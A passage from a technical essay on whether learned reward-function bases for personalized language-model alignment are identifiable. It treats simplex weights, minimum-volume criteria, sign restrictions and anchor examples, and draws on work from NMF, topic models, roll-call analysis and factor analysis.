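Let $c = \frac1K\sum_k\phi_k$ be the centroid of the corners. Move every corner away from it by a factor $t > 1$, and shrink every user's weights towards equality by the same factor:

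$$\phi'_k = c + t(\phi_k - c), \qquad w'_k = \frac1K + \frac1t\Big(w_k - \frac1K\Big).$$

The new weights sum to one, and none is below $\frac1K(1-\frac1t)$, which is positive. Because the differences $\phi_k - c$ sum to zero,

$$\sum_k w'_k\phi'_k = c + t\sum_k w'_k(\phi_k - c) = c + \sum_k w_k(\phi_k - c) = \sum_k w_k\phi_k.$$

Every user's reward is therefore unchanged, whatever users are in the data and however large $t$ is.

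With formality and conciseness as the corners and $t = 2$, the new functions are $1.5\phi_1 - 0.5\phi_2$ and $-0.5\phi_1 + 1.5\phi_2$. Cleo, who cares only about formality, now has weights of (0.75, 0.25). The first function rewards formality but also penalizes conciseness. An analyst who looked at its highest-scoring responses might therefore call it "formal and wordy", even though no user wants wordy responses.

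The difference would matter to a developer who used the functions separately. Bose and colleagues suggest combining LoRe with methods that train one language model for each reward function and blend the models according to a user's weights. The model for the first function would learn to be wordy, and blending it with the second model might not cancel the wordiness exactly, because language models don't combine as precisely as reward functions.

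Counting parameters gives the same conclusion. If the users' weights span all $K$ dimensions, a mixing matrix keeps everyone's weights summing to one only if each of its rows sums to one. For eight functions, this gives eight equations and leaves 56 of the 64 parameters free. Nonnegativity adds only inequalities, which remove no free parameters if everyone's weights are strictly positive, because a small enough change in any of the 56 directions keeps them positive. Both methods compute their weights with a softmax, whose outputs are always strictly positive.

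PAL, an earlier method that Bose and colleagues compare with theirs, has the same ambiguity. One version represents each user by an "ideal point", an average of prototypes with simplex weights. Moving the prototypes outward and shrinking the weights leaves every ideal point unchanged.

### Moving the corners inward

The corners can also move inward if no user is close to them. Suppose $K = 2$ and every user's weight on formality is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the users occupy only the middle 40% of the segment. Any two points on the line with all the users between them can then serve as corners.

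| | Original corners | Moved outward | Moved inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | $\phi_1$ | $1.5\phi_1 - 0.5\phi_2$ | $0.7\phi_1 + 0.3\phi_2$ |
| Second function | $\phi_2$ | $-0.5\phi_1 + 1.5\phi_2$ | $0.3\phi_1 + 0.7\phi_2$ |
| User who most values formality | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| User in the middle | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| User who most values conciseness | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

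All three columns give the same rewards. In the last one, two users each appear to use only one criterion, although everyone in the population weighs both. Weights of (1, 0) in a fitted model are therefore no evidence that anyone judges by a single criterion.

The corners can move inward only as far as the simplex still contains every user, but the likelihood doesn't limit how far outward they can move. LoRe's published objective has no penalty on the basis, so their final positions depend on the starting values and on when training stops.

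Lee and colleagues' loss is different because it depends on more than the user's total reward. For each pair, it computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $s^2$ of the $K$ reward gaps, using the user's weights as probabilities. It then predicts a choice probability of

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the usual constant. Moving the corners leaves $\mu$ alone but changes $s^2$. Take the user in the middle and a pair whose gaps are 3 on formality and −1 on conciseness. The predicted probability is 65% with the original corners, 59% with the outward ones and 71% with the inward ones.

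So this loss can be lower for some corners than for others. When the model predicts a choice correctly, a smaller variance makes that choice more probable, so training probably tends to pull the corners towards the users. That could stop the corners drifting outward, but it would favour the last column of the table over the true corners. Lee and colleagues also add a penalty that keeps the $K$ Gaussians apart. This penalty affects how users get their weights but does not directly restrict the reward functions.

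### Pure users and pure pairs

A pure user is one whose reward depends on only one basis function. With simplex weights, such a user sits exactly on a corner. Suppose every basis function has at least one pure user, and the analyst accepts only fits in which this is true. Then the corners are unique apart from their order, as long as no corner is a weighted sum of the others. This is because all users lie inside the simplex and some sit on each corner, which makes the corners the outermost users.

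Users' choices can sometimes refute this assumption. With three functions, it implies that the users' rewards form a triangular cloud with a user at each corner, so a round cloud would contradict it. With two functions, the assumption can't be tested this way, because a cloud on a line always has two ends. A triangular cloud doesn't confirm the assumption. If each of three groups of users split its weight equally between a different two of three criteria, the groups would also form a triangle, and an analyst would mistake each blend for a criterion.

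Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires both the weights and the functions to be nonnegative. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003) gives conditions under which the factorization has only one solution, apart from order and scale. The paper considers images built from parts that can each take several positions, such as a swimmer's limbs. Each part in each position must have a pixel that nothing else lights up, and the images must include every combination of positions.

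For preferences, the equivalent of such a pixel would be a pure pair, which is a pair of responses that differ on only one basis function. The three-user example has pure users and pure pairs for both functions. Cleo's reward gaps on pairs A and B were 2 and 0, and Dan's were 0 and 1. Suppose someone fits two other nonnegative functions with nonnegative weights.

1. Cleo's gap on B is a sum of nonnegative terms that equals 0, so every term is 0. Any function she gives weight to must have a gap of 0 on B.
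2. By the same argument, any function Dan gives weight to must have a gap of 0 on A.
3. Cleo needs a function with a positive gap on A and Dan needs one with a positive gap on B, so these must be different functions.
4. Cleo can't also put weight on Dan's function, because that would give her a positive gap on B. The same goes for Dan and Cleo's function, so both users are pure in every fit.

Nonnegativity and pure users are not enough to identify the factors. Suppose $\phi_1$ has gaps of 2 and 1 on two pairs, and $\phi_2$ has gaps of 1 and 2. The first outward function from the table then has gaps of 2.5 and 0.5, and the second has gaps of 0.5 and 2.5. These gaps are still nonnegative, and so are Cleo's weights of (0.75, 0.25). Pure users keep the corners from moving inward, and adding pure pairs also keeps them from moving outward.

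Topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics, use a similar assumption. In *Learning Topic Models – Going Beyond SVD*, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra (2012) assume that every topic has an anchor word, a word with at least some minimum probability in that topic and zero probability in all the others. "Goalkeeper" might be an anchor word for football. They proved that an algorithm can then recover the topics efficiently, given enough documents with sufficiently varied mixes of topics.

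This works for words because a word's frequency can't be negative, but the gaps between two responses usually can be. If all weights and gaps were nonnegative, all reward gaps would be too, and nobody would prefer the second response in any pair, except by mistake. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't help when people truly disagree about a pair. For example, the pair that Ana and Ben disagreed about had a gap vector of (1, −2), which has mixed signs in either order. So we can use people's choices to test whether weights and gaps are all nonnegative, and any real disagreement about a pair shows that they aren't. The assumption could hold only in a population without such disagreements, which would have little use for personalization.

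Requiring the scores of single responses to be nonnegative, rather than the gaps between them, excludes no bounded function. Comparisons determine each function only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so adding a large enough constant makes any bounded function nonnegative. For the same reason, a score of zero has no particular meaning.

### The smallest enclosing simplex

The corners can be unique without pure users or nonnegative functions if the analyst also applies the minimum-volume criterion, which chooses the smallest simplex that contains every user's reward. This rules out moving the corners outward by a factor of $t$, because that multiplies the volume by $t^{K-1}$, or 128 for eight functions and $t = 2$. Rescaling or mixing the coordinates doesn't change which simplex is smallest, because it multiplies every volume by the same number.

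In the two-function example, the smallest simplex is the segment from 0.3 to 0.7, so the criterion would pick the inward corners. To get the true ones, the users have to be more spread out. Xiao Fu, Wing-Kin Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Blind Separation of Quasi-Stationary Sources*, proved that minimizing the volume recovers the true corners if the weights are sufficiently scattered. For simplex weights this means two things:

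- Some weighted average of the users' weight vectors reaches every point of the ball that just fits inside the simplex of possible weights. The ball has its centre at equal weights and a radius of $1/\sqrt{K(K-1)}$.
- Rotating the simplex about its centre always leaves at least one user outside, unless the rotation only swaps corners. (Reflections count as rotations here.)

Every simplex that contains all the users must also contain the ball. The smallest simplexes that contain a ball are the regular ones that fit tightly around it, and these are all rotations of each other. The second condition rules out all of them except the true one.

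With two functions, the "ball" is the whole segment, so the condition requires a pure user at each end. With more functions, it can hold without any pure users. For example, if users divide their weight in every possible way that keeps each weight within some limit, the condition holds when that limit is above $2/K$, which is 67% for three functions, 50% for four and 25% for eight.

But every function needs some users who give it a weight of exactly zero, because the ball touches every face of the simplex. This requirement fails for any criterion that everybody cares about. Suppose the three true functions are accuracy, formality and conciseness, and everyone puts at least 40% of their weight on accuracy. If the users otherwise fill the triangle, the smallest triangle that contains them has corners at accuracy, at 0.4 accuracy plus 0.6 formality, and at 0.4 accuracy plus 0.6 conciseness.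 A developer who labelled the second corner "formality" and asked a language model to maximize it would get more accurate responses as well.

The data can't show whether the condition holds, as an example with formality, conciseness and humour makes clear. Suppose every user gives 60% of their weight to one criterion, 40% to another and nothing to the third, with all six arrangements equally common. Now consider these functions:

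$$\begin{aligned}\psi_1 &= -0.2\phi_1 + 0.6\phi_2 + 0.6\phi_3,\\ \psi_2 &= 0.6\phi_1 - 0.2\phi_2 + 0.6\phi_3,\\ \psi_3 &= 0.6\phi_1 + 0.6\phi_2 - 0.2\phi_3.\end{aligned}$$

Each new function rewards two criteria and slightly penalizes the third. A user with weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) on the original functions has weights (0, 0.25, 0.75) on the new ones, and the other users' weights are also 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in some order. The new triangle has only 64% of the area of the original, so the minimum-volume criterion rules out the true functions.

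An analyst who then checked the fitted weights would find them sufficiently scattered, since the largest share is 75%. But the data would look exactly the same if $\psi_1$, $\psi_2$ and $\psi_3$ were the true criteria and people really split their weight 75 to 25. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. An analyst can check whether the smallest simplex is unique, but has to assume that the true simplex is the smallest one.

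Noise also makes the corners hard to locate, because the most extreme users determine their positions. With 15 answers per user, as in the earlier example, the standard error of one weight is at least 0.52, more than half the range from 0 to 1. Adding users without adding answers per user can make the estimated corners less accurate, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of users. A practical method would have to let some users fall outside the simplex, and the corners would then depend on how many it allows.

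### Whether people's weights share a sign

All of this assumes that people's weights are nonnegative. For formality, that would mean nobody prefers the less formal of two otherwise equal responses. This seems unlikely, and Lee and colleagues illustrate the need for personalization with a disagreement about formality.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested whether weights share a sign, using ten public data sets with about 20,000 raters in total. The raters judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. Higashi also analysed two smaller data sets, one with ratings of smells and one in which a second group of people rated some of the same artworks. Higashi gave each item a position on eight dimensions and compared four models, each of which contains the one before:

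- **D0** gives everyone the same weights.
- **D1** multiplies each population weight by a positive factor that varies between people, so people can differ in emphasis but not in sign.
- **D2** lets each person's weights take any sign.
- **D3** adds a separate adjustment for each person and item.

D1 is the nonnegativity assumption without the requirement that weights sum to one, since an analyst can reverse any dimension with a negative population weight. Higashi trained the models on some people, estimated other people's weights from a few of their judgements, and predicted their remaining judgements.

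The table gives some of the results. Gains are increases in the correlation between predicted and actual judgements. The last column gives the share of raters whose estimated weights have a negative cosine with the population's weights. The number of judgements Higashi used to estimate each person's weights differs between rows.

| Judgements | Raters | Gain from D0 to D1 | Gain from D1 to D2 | Opposed overall |
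|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging faces by similarity | 1,682 | +0.039 | +0.002 | not reported |
| Attractiveness of faces | 2,501 | +0.033 | +0.001 | 1.6% |
| Artworks | 551 | +0.123 | +0.021 | 9.6% |
| Same artworks, other raters | 129 | +0.028 | +0.007 | 3.1% |
| Photographs | 175 | +0.017 | +0.020 | 0% |

Same-sign weights were mostly sufficient for faces. D2 did slightly better in two face data sets, by 0.018 and 0.006, but in the second, where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, no rater opposed the population overall. D3 didn't improve predictions of judgements of new faces in any data set.

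For artworks, by contrast, the raters' weights varied most along a direction that closely matched a preference for abstract versus figurative art, and 28% of raters had weights of the opposite sign to the population's. These raters were not a separate group. The distribution had a single peak, and the population's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. A Gaussian distribution with that mean would put 27% of raters on the other side of zero.

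The 28% is much higher than the 9.6% who opposed the population overall because a person can reverse one criterion and still agree with the population on the rest. This is clearest among the photograph raters, 29% of whom were on the opposite side of their main direction of variation, though none opposed the population overall.

The reversals also depended on who was rating. When 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, both gains were a quarter to a third as large. Reducing the first sample to a similar size didn't remove the difference. The samples also differed on a simpler measure that needs no fitted axes. In the original sample, 17% of raters gave abstract art higher ratings than figurative art, compared with 7% in the second. Higashi can't determine whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible.

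Raters can disagree without their weights having opposite signs. The joke raters agreed least about what was good, but letting their weights change sign added at most 0.007 to the correlation. Their estimated weights were too noisy to support many conclusions about individuals. For smells, none of the models predicted individual differences reliably.

Higashi formulated the four models after analysing the first data set and did not preregister the study, so the results are partly exploratory. They also concern ratings of images and jokes, not comparisons of text, so a developer can't assume that preferences about responses resemble those about faces. For a stylistic criterion such as formality, abstract art is perhaps a closer match than faces, because people can like either end of the scale.

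Real comparisons of responses provide a little evidence. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single basis function to 200 Community Alignment users, five times each, allowing weights of either sign, and only 13 of the 1,000 fitted weights were negative. Very few people seem to reverse the consensus as a whole. But a single function can't show whether people reverse particular criteria, as the photograph raters did, and the penalty on individual differences may have pulled some weights towards the population's.

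### Reversals that a learned basis absorbs

A model with nonnegative weights can still represent opposite preferences if its basis is learned, because training can place the same content on two dimensions with opposite signs. A person who wants the opposite of what most people want then puts a positive weight on the second dimension. Higashi therefore warns against concluding that people's weights share a sign when such a model predicts as well as one with free signs.

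D1 forbids negative weights, yet for the artworks its predictions reversed the preference for abstract or figurative art for 16% of raters, almost as many as the 17% in D2. In a simulation where Higashi reversed the preference of exactly 10% of raters, D2 beat D1 by only 0.005.

Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights directly from their ratings, without the trained encoder. The main test measures how much worse the predictions become when these weights must have the same signs as the population's. In the simulation, predictions became noticeably worse for 10.4% of raters, close to the true 10%. The figure was 53% for the real artworks, and 3% and 16% for two face data sets.

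This test still depends on the basis, because the sign of a weight depends on it. When Higashi rotated the basis at random or switched to principal components, the 53% became 54–60%, and the 25% for photographs fell to 12–21%. Artworks still showed the most reversal, but the exact percentages mean little by themselves. The cosine between a person's weights and the population's doesn't change under rotation, but it doesn't detect people who reverse only one criterion.

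Restricting the signs can also improve prediction when the weights are hard to estimate. For the attractiveness of faces, it raised the correlation by 0.045 because it prevented the weights from fitting noise. Nonnegative weights may therefore be worth using even if they don't identify the axes. In the two experiments in which people arranged faces, Higashi required the items' positions to be nonnegative as well, as NMF does, and this reduced the correlation by 0.02–0.03.

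### A function and its opposite

A developer can also include reversals deliberately by giving the model both a function $v$ and its opposite $-v$. With simplex weights $a$ and $1-a$, a user's reward is $(2a-1)v$, where the coefficient $2a-1$ can be positive or negative. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a single function with signed weights can represent the same rewards, and the two versions predicted almost equally well on synthetic users.

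The weights are harder to interpret, however. If $v$ is formality, a user with weights (0.5, 0.5) doesn't care about formality, because the two halves cancel, but the weights could be misread as valuing formal and casual responses equally. A developer who counted basis functions would also find two criteria where there is only one.

If the functions are two opposite pairs, $v_1$, $-v_1$, $v_2$ and $-v_2$, the weights are not unique even after the developer has fixed the functions. Weights of (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) both give a reward of $0.3v_1 + 0.1v_2$, so whether the user puts 40% or 50% of their weight on $v_1$ can't be determined from the data. The data determine only the difference between the weights in each pair, and these differences are the signed weights that the developer was trying to avoid.

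A simplex with $K+1$ corners can enclose any finite group of users in a $K$-dimensional subspace, whatever the signs of their weights. So 8 functions, rather than 14, are enough for the seven attributes in Shenfeld and colleagues' simulation, where users can want either pole of each attribute. Each user's weights are then unique for a given set of corners. But 8 functions are too few for each of the 14 poles to have its own, so an analyst who wants one function for "verbose" and another for "concise" has to accept weights that the data don't determine.

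## Fixing axes with anchor examples or with data from several contexts

Sparsity and nonnegative weights are assumptions about people's preferences in general, but a developer can also fix the axes with outside information about particular cases. An anchor is an example, item or person whose position on the factors the developer sets in advance. For example, if a copy editor judges one response to be two points more formal than another and equally concise, the developer can reject every basis in which that pair's gap vector is not (2, 0).

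Changes between contexts can also help fix the axes. People may care more about formality when they choose a work email than when they choose a message to a friend, and how their choices shift can reveal where the formality axis lies.

### Counting anchors

Suppose the gap vectors of $K$ response pairs are known and linearly independent, and let them be the columns of a matrix $D_0$. Mixing the functions with $R$ changes $D_0$ to $RD_0$. Keeping the known gaps requires $RD_0 = D_0$, and multiplying both sides on the right by $D_0^{-1}$ gives $R = I$. This rules out any mixing, including changes to the order, sign or scale of the functions. Knowing the weights of $K$ users has the same effect if their weight vectors are linearly independent.

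With only $m$ anchors, $R$ must leave every weighted sum of the anchors in place, but it can send each of the other $K-m$ directions almost anywhere. This leaves $K(K-m)$ free parameters, or $(K-m)(K-m-1)/2$ if another assumption already restricts $R$ to rotations. The table gives these counts for eight functions.

| Independent anchors | Free parameters, any mixing matrix | Free parameters, rotations only |
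|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 28 |
| 1 | 56 | 21 |
| 4 | 32 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 0, but one sign is still free |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

These counts assume that each anchor has a score on all eight functions. If labellers judge only formality, each pair provides one equation instead of eight. Eight independent pairs then fix the first row of $R$, and therefore the formality function, but not any user's weight on formality. The same problem arose in the three-user example, where replacing formality with the sum of formality and conciseness left the conciseness function unchanged but reduced Ben's weight on conciseness from 1 to 0.

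Fixing the weights takes a different kind of anchor, such as a pair of responses that differ only by one point of formality. A user's formality weight equals the difference between that user's rewards for the two responses. This difference is the same in every basis, so one such pair fixes every user's formality weight. Such a pair is hard to find because the responses have to match on everything else that people care about.

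With exactly $K$ anchors, the developer can't use the data to check the anchor scores, because some mixing matrix will reproduce any independent scores the developer assigns. Bai and Ng's convention assigns such scores by setting $K$ rows of the loading matrix to the identity, which requires no knowledge about those rows. Additional anchors can reveal a mistake. For example, if labellers count contractions as informal but no user cares about contractions, no mixture of the learned functions will match the labellers' scores on a large set of pairs, and the developer can measure the mismatch.

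### Nearly parallel anchors

Labellers make errors, and the effect of an error depends on how different the anchors are. If the labellers report $D_0 + E$ instead of $D_0$, the developer will choose the mixing matrix that satisfies $RD_0 = D_0 + E$, which is

$$R = I + E D_0^{-1}.$$

Suppose two anchor pairs have gap vectors (1, 0) and (1, $\delta$). The labellers score every gap correctly except the second pair's formality gap, which they score as 1.1 instead of 1. The function that the developer labels "formality" is then $\phi_1 + (0.1/\delta)\,\phi_2$.

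| Second pair's true gap vector | Angle between the anchors | Function labelled "formality" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45° | $\phi_1 + 0.1\phi_2$ |
| (1, 0.2) | 11° | $\phi_1 + 0.5\phi_2$ |
| (1, 0.1) | 6° | $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ |

The two pairs differ only in conciseness, so the extra 0.1 has to be fitted by the conciseness coefficient. The less the pairs differ, the larger that coefficient has to be. In the last row, a 10% error in one score is enough to make the "formality" function reward conciseness as much as formality.

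In general, an error can grow by a factor of up to $1/s_{\min}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $D_0$. For two unit-length anchors separated by an angle $\theta$, this factor is $1/(\sqrt2\,\sin(\theta/2))$, which is 1 at 90 degrees and about 8 at 10 degrees.

Fitting $R$ by least squares to more anchors averages out independent errors. Suppose the formality and conciseness gaps each have a standard deviation of 1, and labelling errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 anchors, the unwanted conciseness coefficient is typically about 0.05 if the two gaps are uncorrelated and about 0.16 if their correlation is 0.95. Responses from a language model may well have correlated gaps, so a developer should choose anchors that separate the criteria, such as responses that are both formal and short.

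### Reference legislators and reference votes

Political scientists use anchors to place legislators on a scale from left to right. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, give each legislator $i$ an ideal point $x_i$ in a $d$-dimensional policy space. A legislator tends to vote for a proposal when its position $\zeta_j$ is closer to $x_i$ than the position $\psi_j$ that would result from rejecting it. With utilities that fall with squared distance, the term $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ cancels, and the probability of a yes vote is

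$$F(\beta_j\cdot x_i - \alpha_j),$$

where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function, $\beta_j$ is proportional to $\zeta_j - \psi_j$, and $\alpha_j$ is an offset for the proposal.

Apart from the offset and the choice of $F$, this is a reward factorization in which legislators are the users and proposals are the pairs. The offset also lets an analyst shift every ideal point by the same vector and adjust the $\alpha_j$ to compensate. The model therefore needs $d^2$ restrictions for mixing and $d$ for the shift, or $d(d+1)$ in total. Clinton and colleagues meet this requirement by fixing the ideal points of $d+1$ legislators. They credit the general conditions to Rivers (2003). In two dimensions, this takes three legislators whose ideal points do not lie on one line.

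Fixing a one-dimensional scale takes two anchors. For example, Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, can be placed at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1. Only requiring the ideal points to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 leaves the direction of the scale undetermined.

Anchors matter less when a one-dimensional model fits well. For the 106th House of Representatives, such a model classified 89.9% of individual votes correctly. Fixing the positions of two legislators sets only the origin, units and direction of the scale, so choosing a different pair can reverse the order of the legislators but not otherwise change it. In two dimensions, the choice of anchors can change the order in other ways too.

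Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, gives every legislator a standard Gaussian prior. He writes that in two dimensions this leaves eight equivalent solutions, which differ only in the order and signs of the axes. He prefers to anchor proposals rather than legislators, because in higher dimensions it is harder to know which legislators would make good references. He requires a chosen "reference proposal" to have a positive coefficient on the first dimension and zero on the second.

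The count of eight solutions is too low. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so unless the prior on the proposals favours particular axes, every rotation is equally good. The eight solutions are only the rotations that map the axes onto one another. The remedy still works, because keeping the reference proposal on the positive first axis leaves only a flip of the second axis undetermined. In $K$ dimensions, this approach needs $K(K-1)/2$ zeros, one for each free parameter of the rotation.

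Jackman notes that if a one-dimensional model fits well, the votes probably contain little information about a second dimension. In the 105th Senate, 446 of 486 votes distinguished between senators on a single dimension. Similarly, if annotators barely differed in how much they value conciseness, their comparisons would contain little information about a conciseness axis. An anchor would fix the axis, but most of the estimated differences along it could still be noise.

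### Measurements of one factor

Economists often anchor factors by adding measurements. *Estimating Distributions of Treatment Effects* (Carneiro, Hansen and Heckman, 2003) studies how much people gain from going to college. Each person has potential earnings with and without college, but the data never include both for the same person. The model therefore assumes that unobserved factors such as ability or motivation affect the two potential earnings and the decision to attend.

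In the version with a single factor $\theta$, the parts that the observed characteristics don't explain are

$$U_0 = \alpha_0\theta + \varepsilon_0,\qquad U_1 = \alpha_1\theta + \varepsilon_1,\qquad e_s = \alpha_s\theta + \varepsilon_s$$

for earnings without college, earnings with college, and the decision. The errors are independent of the factor and of each other. After correcting for who chooses college, an analyst can estimate the covariance of the decision with each kind of earnings. These covariances are $\alpha_0\alpha_s\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\alpha_1\alpha_s\sigma_\theta^2$. Setting $\sigma_\theta^2 = 1$ and $\alpha_s = 1$ gives $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, and their product is the covariance between the two kinds of earnings, which the data could never show directly.

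With several factors, rotation becomes possible. Carneiro and colleagues assume that the factors are mutually independent and add measurement equations to pin them down. A measurement that depends on one factor only is especially useful for this. Let two tests measure ability, $M_1 = \theta_1 + e_1$ and $M_2 = \lambda\theta_1 + e_2$, and let an outcome depend on ability and motivation, $Y = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + u$. If the factors and errors are independent, motivation drops out of three covariances:

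$$\mathrm{Cov}(M_1,M_2) = \lambda\sigma_1^2,\quad \mathrm{Cov}(M_1,Y) = \alpha_1\sigma_1^2,\quad \mathrm{Cov}(M_2,Y) = \lambda\alpha_1\sigma_1^2.$$

If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, then $\lambda = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, $\sigma_1^2 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. The coefficient of 1 in the first test sets the units.

The independence assumption is important. If ability and motivation had a covariance of 0.4 and $\alpha_2$ were 0.5, the estimate of $\alpha_1$ would be 0.2 too high. People's values are probably correlated, so a preference model would need separate measurements for each factor, which would also let an analyst estimate the correlations. For instance, users could answer two survey questions about formality and two about conciseness. Unlike comparisons, these answers would depend on users knowing their own preferences.

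### Anchors that the analyst doesn't have to name

Sometimes anchors only need to exist. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) study models that use a neural network to generate many observed features from a few factors. They assume that each factor has at least two anchor features whose average values depend only on that factor, and in the same way. Anchor words play a similar role in topic models.

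If the analyst knows the anchor features, the factors are unique up to a separate transformation of each one, $z_k = g_k(\tilde z_k)$. Each factor can be stretched or bent, but not mixed with the others. Moran and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the analyst can find the anchors from the covariance matrix. Two anchors for the same factor have the same covariance with every other feature, so their rows in the matrix match. The factors may be correlated.

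In a simulation, seven features depended on two factors with a correlation of 0.6. The sparse model started with five factors, set three to zero and recovered the other two, while a standard model recovered only one of them fairly well. The features that depended on the first factor alone had averages $z_1$, $2z_1$ and $3z_1^2$, so they did not meet the theorem's requirement of an exact match. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing anchors to differ by a constant multiple, as $z_1$ and $2z_1$ do, but requires their averages to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in the factor.

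For preferences, the features would be pairs of responses, and each basis function would need two pairs whose responses differ on it alone. The theorems assume additive Gaussian noise, so they don't apply directly to binary choices. A more serious problem is that pairs can match even when their responses differ on more than one basis function. Suppose a language model always makes formal responses wordier by the same proportion. Many pairs will then have gap vectors proportional to (1, −1), and their covariances will match just as well as those of true anchors. The proofs rule this out by assuming that only anchors match. But the pattern seems quite likely in generated text, and the method would treat "formal and wordy" as one factor.

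### Labelled directions in reward models

Developers of reward models can ask labellers to compare responses on one attribute at a time, such as "Which is more formal?" A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the answers gives a formality function, up to scale and an offset for each prompt. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, automate this, including the choice of attributes:

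1. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs.
2. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends.
3. It judges which of two options scores higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its verdicts into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction in a frozen 4,096-dimensional embedding that best predicts the scores for each dimension.

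The directions then stay fixed while the system estimates each user's weights. The language model supplies all the reasons and labels. People take part only afterwards, when they make choices and, in some conditions, correct what the system infers from those choices.

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. For participants who only made choices, predictions from the named dimensions were more accurate than those from the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This is good evidence that the dimensions span a useful subspace, but it is only a weak test of the names. The same number of unnamed principal components did as well for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas.

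Participants' corrections are a better test of whether the directions match their names. After each choice, the system showed some participants statements about three dimensions. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could adjust it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". If a direction didn't match its name, these corrections should improve accuracy very little. The table shows how much accuracy improved compared with using the same dimensions without corrections.

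| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Five-point scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Three of the four results suggest that names and directions agree at least roughly. But in all four cases, including the one in which accuracy didn't improve, participants preferred the summaries based on their corrections. So people's approval of a description of their preferences is weak evidence that it is accurate.

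Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, but did not test them on people. These dimensions overlap more than those for dilemmas, films or wines. On average, the other 14 predict about 46% of the variance in a given dimension, compared with 10–17% in those three domains. The named dimensions may overlap even more, because the calculation first makes the directions perpendicular. With this much overlap, small labelling errors can tilt an axis a long way, as they do with nearly parallel anchors.

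### Anchors for level and noise

Labels of overall quality solve a different problem. Comparisons alone leave the level of the rewards undetermined, and also their scale if the model has to learn the amount of noise. Fang and colleagues fix both for a model that predicts a mean reward $r$ and a noise level $s$ for each response. They add two yes-or-no labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. The probability of passing threshold $k$ is

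$$q_k = F\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Writing $z_k = F^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two linear equations, with the solution

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them 93% and 69% of the time, respectively. Then $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, so its noise level and mean reward are both 2.

These labels also remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt, so scores become comparable across prompts. But they don't fix any axes, because a label of overall quality depends on the total reward, and mixing the basis functions doesn't change the total. To fix the axes, the developer would need labels for separate criteria.

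### An axis in the wrong place

Anchors place an axis where the labellers' concept is, which may not be where the developer wants it. Suppose labellers tend to see wordy responses as more formal, so their formality scores are really $\phi_1 - 0.5\phi_2$. If their conciseness scores are accurate, the anchored functions are $\phi_1 - 0.5\phi_2$ and $\phi_2$. Cleo, who cares only about formality, then has weights of (1, 0.5), because

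$$1\,(\phi_1 - 0.5\phi_2) + 0.5\,\phi_2 = \phi_1.$$

An analyst would conclude that she also values conciseness. The predictions are still correct, and the labellers' scores fit perfectly because their concept lies in the reward subspace. More anchors from the same labellers would only make the developer more certain of the wrong axis.

Shared errors of this kind are more likely when a language model assigns the labels, because the same model's biases affect every label. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the same model to propose the dimensions and to score them. They acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the model's biases, and they did not compare the dimensions with an independent set of categories. Fang and colleagues took their quality labels from other reward models or from language-model judges, so the scale they identify is the one those sources use.

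The label itself may also be ambiguous. One labeller may consistently judge formality by vocabulary, and another may consistently judge it by politeness. A concept's direction can also shift when a different model writes the responses. An anchored axis is therefore best described by who labelled it, how, and on which responses, for example "formality as this model judged it on these responses".

### The same people in two contexts

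Data from several contexts can fix the axes without anyone labelling them. Turn the table of reward gaps on its side, so that it has a row for each pair and a column for each user. In context $c$, it is

$$M_c = V D_c W^\top,$$

where the rows of $V$ are the gap vectors and the rows of $W$ are the user weights. The matrix $D_c$ is diagonal, and its entry $d_{ck}$ says how much more or less function $k$ counts in that context. Everyone's weight on function $k$ changes by the same factor.

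If $V$ and $W$ have $K$ independent columns and $D_2$ has no zeros on its diagonal, the pseudoinverse of $M_2$ (a generalization of the inverse to matrices that aren't square) is $M_2^+ = (W^\top)^+ D_2^{-1} V^+$. Therefore

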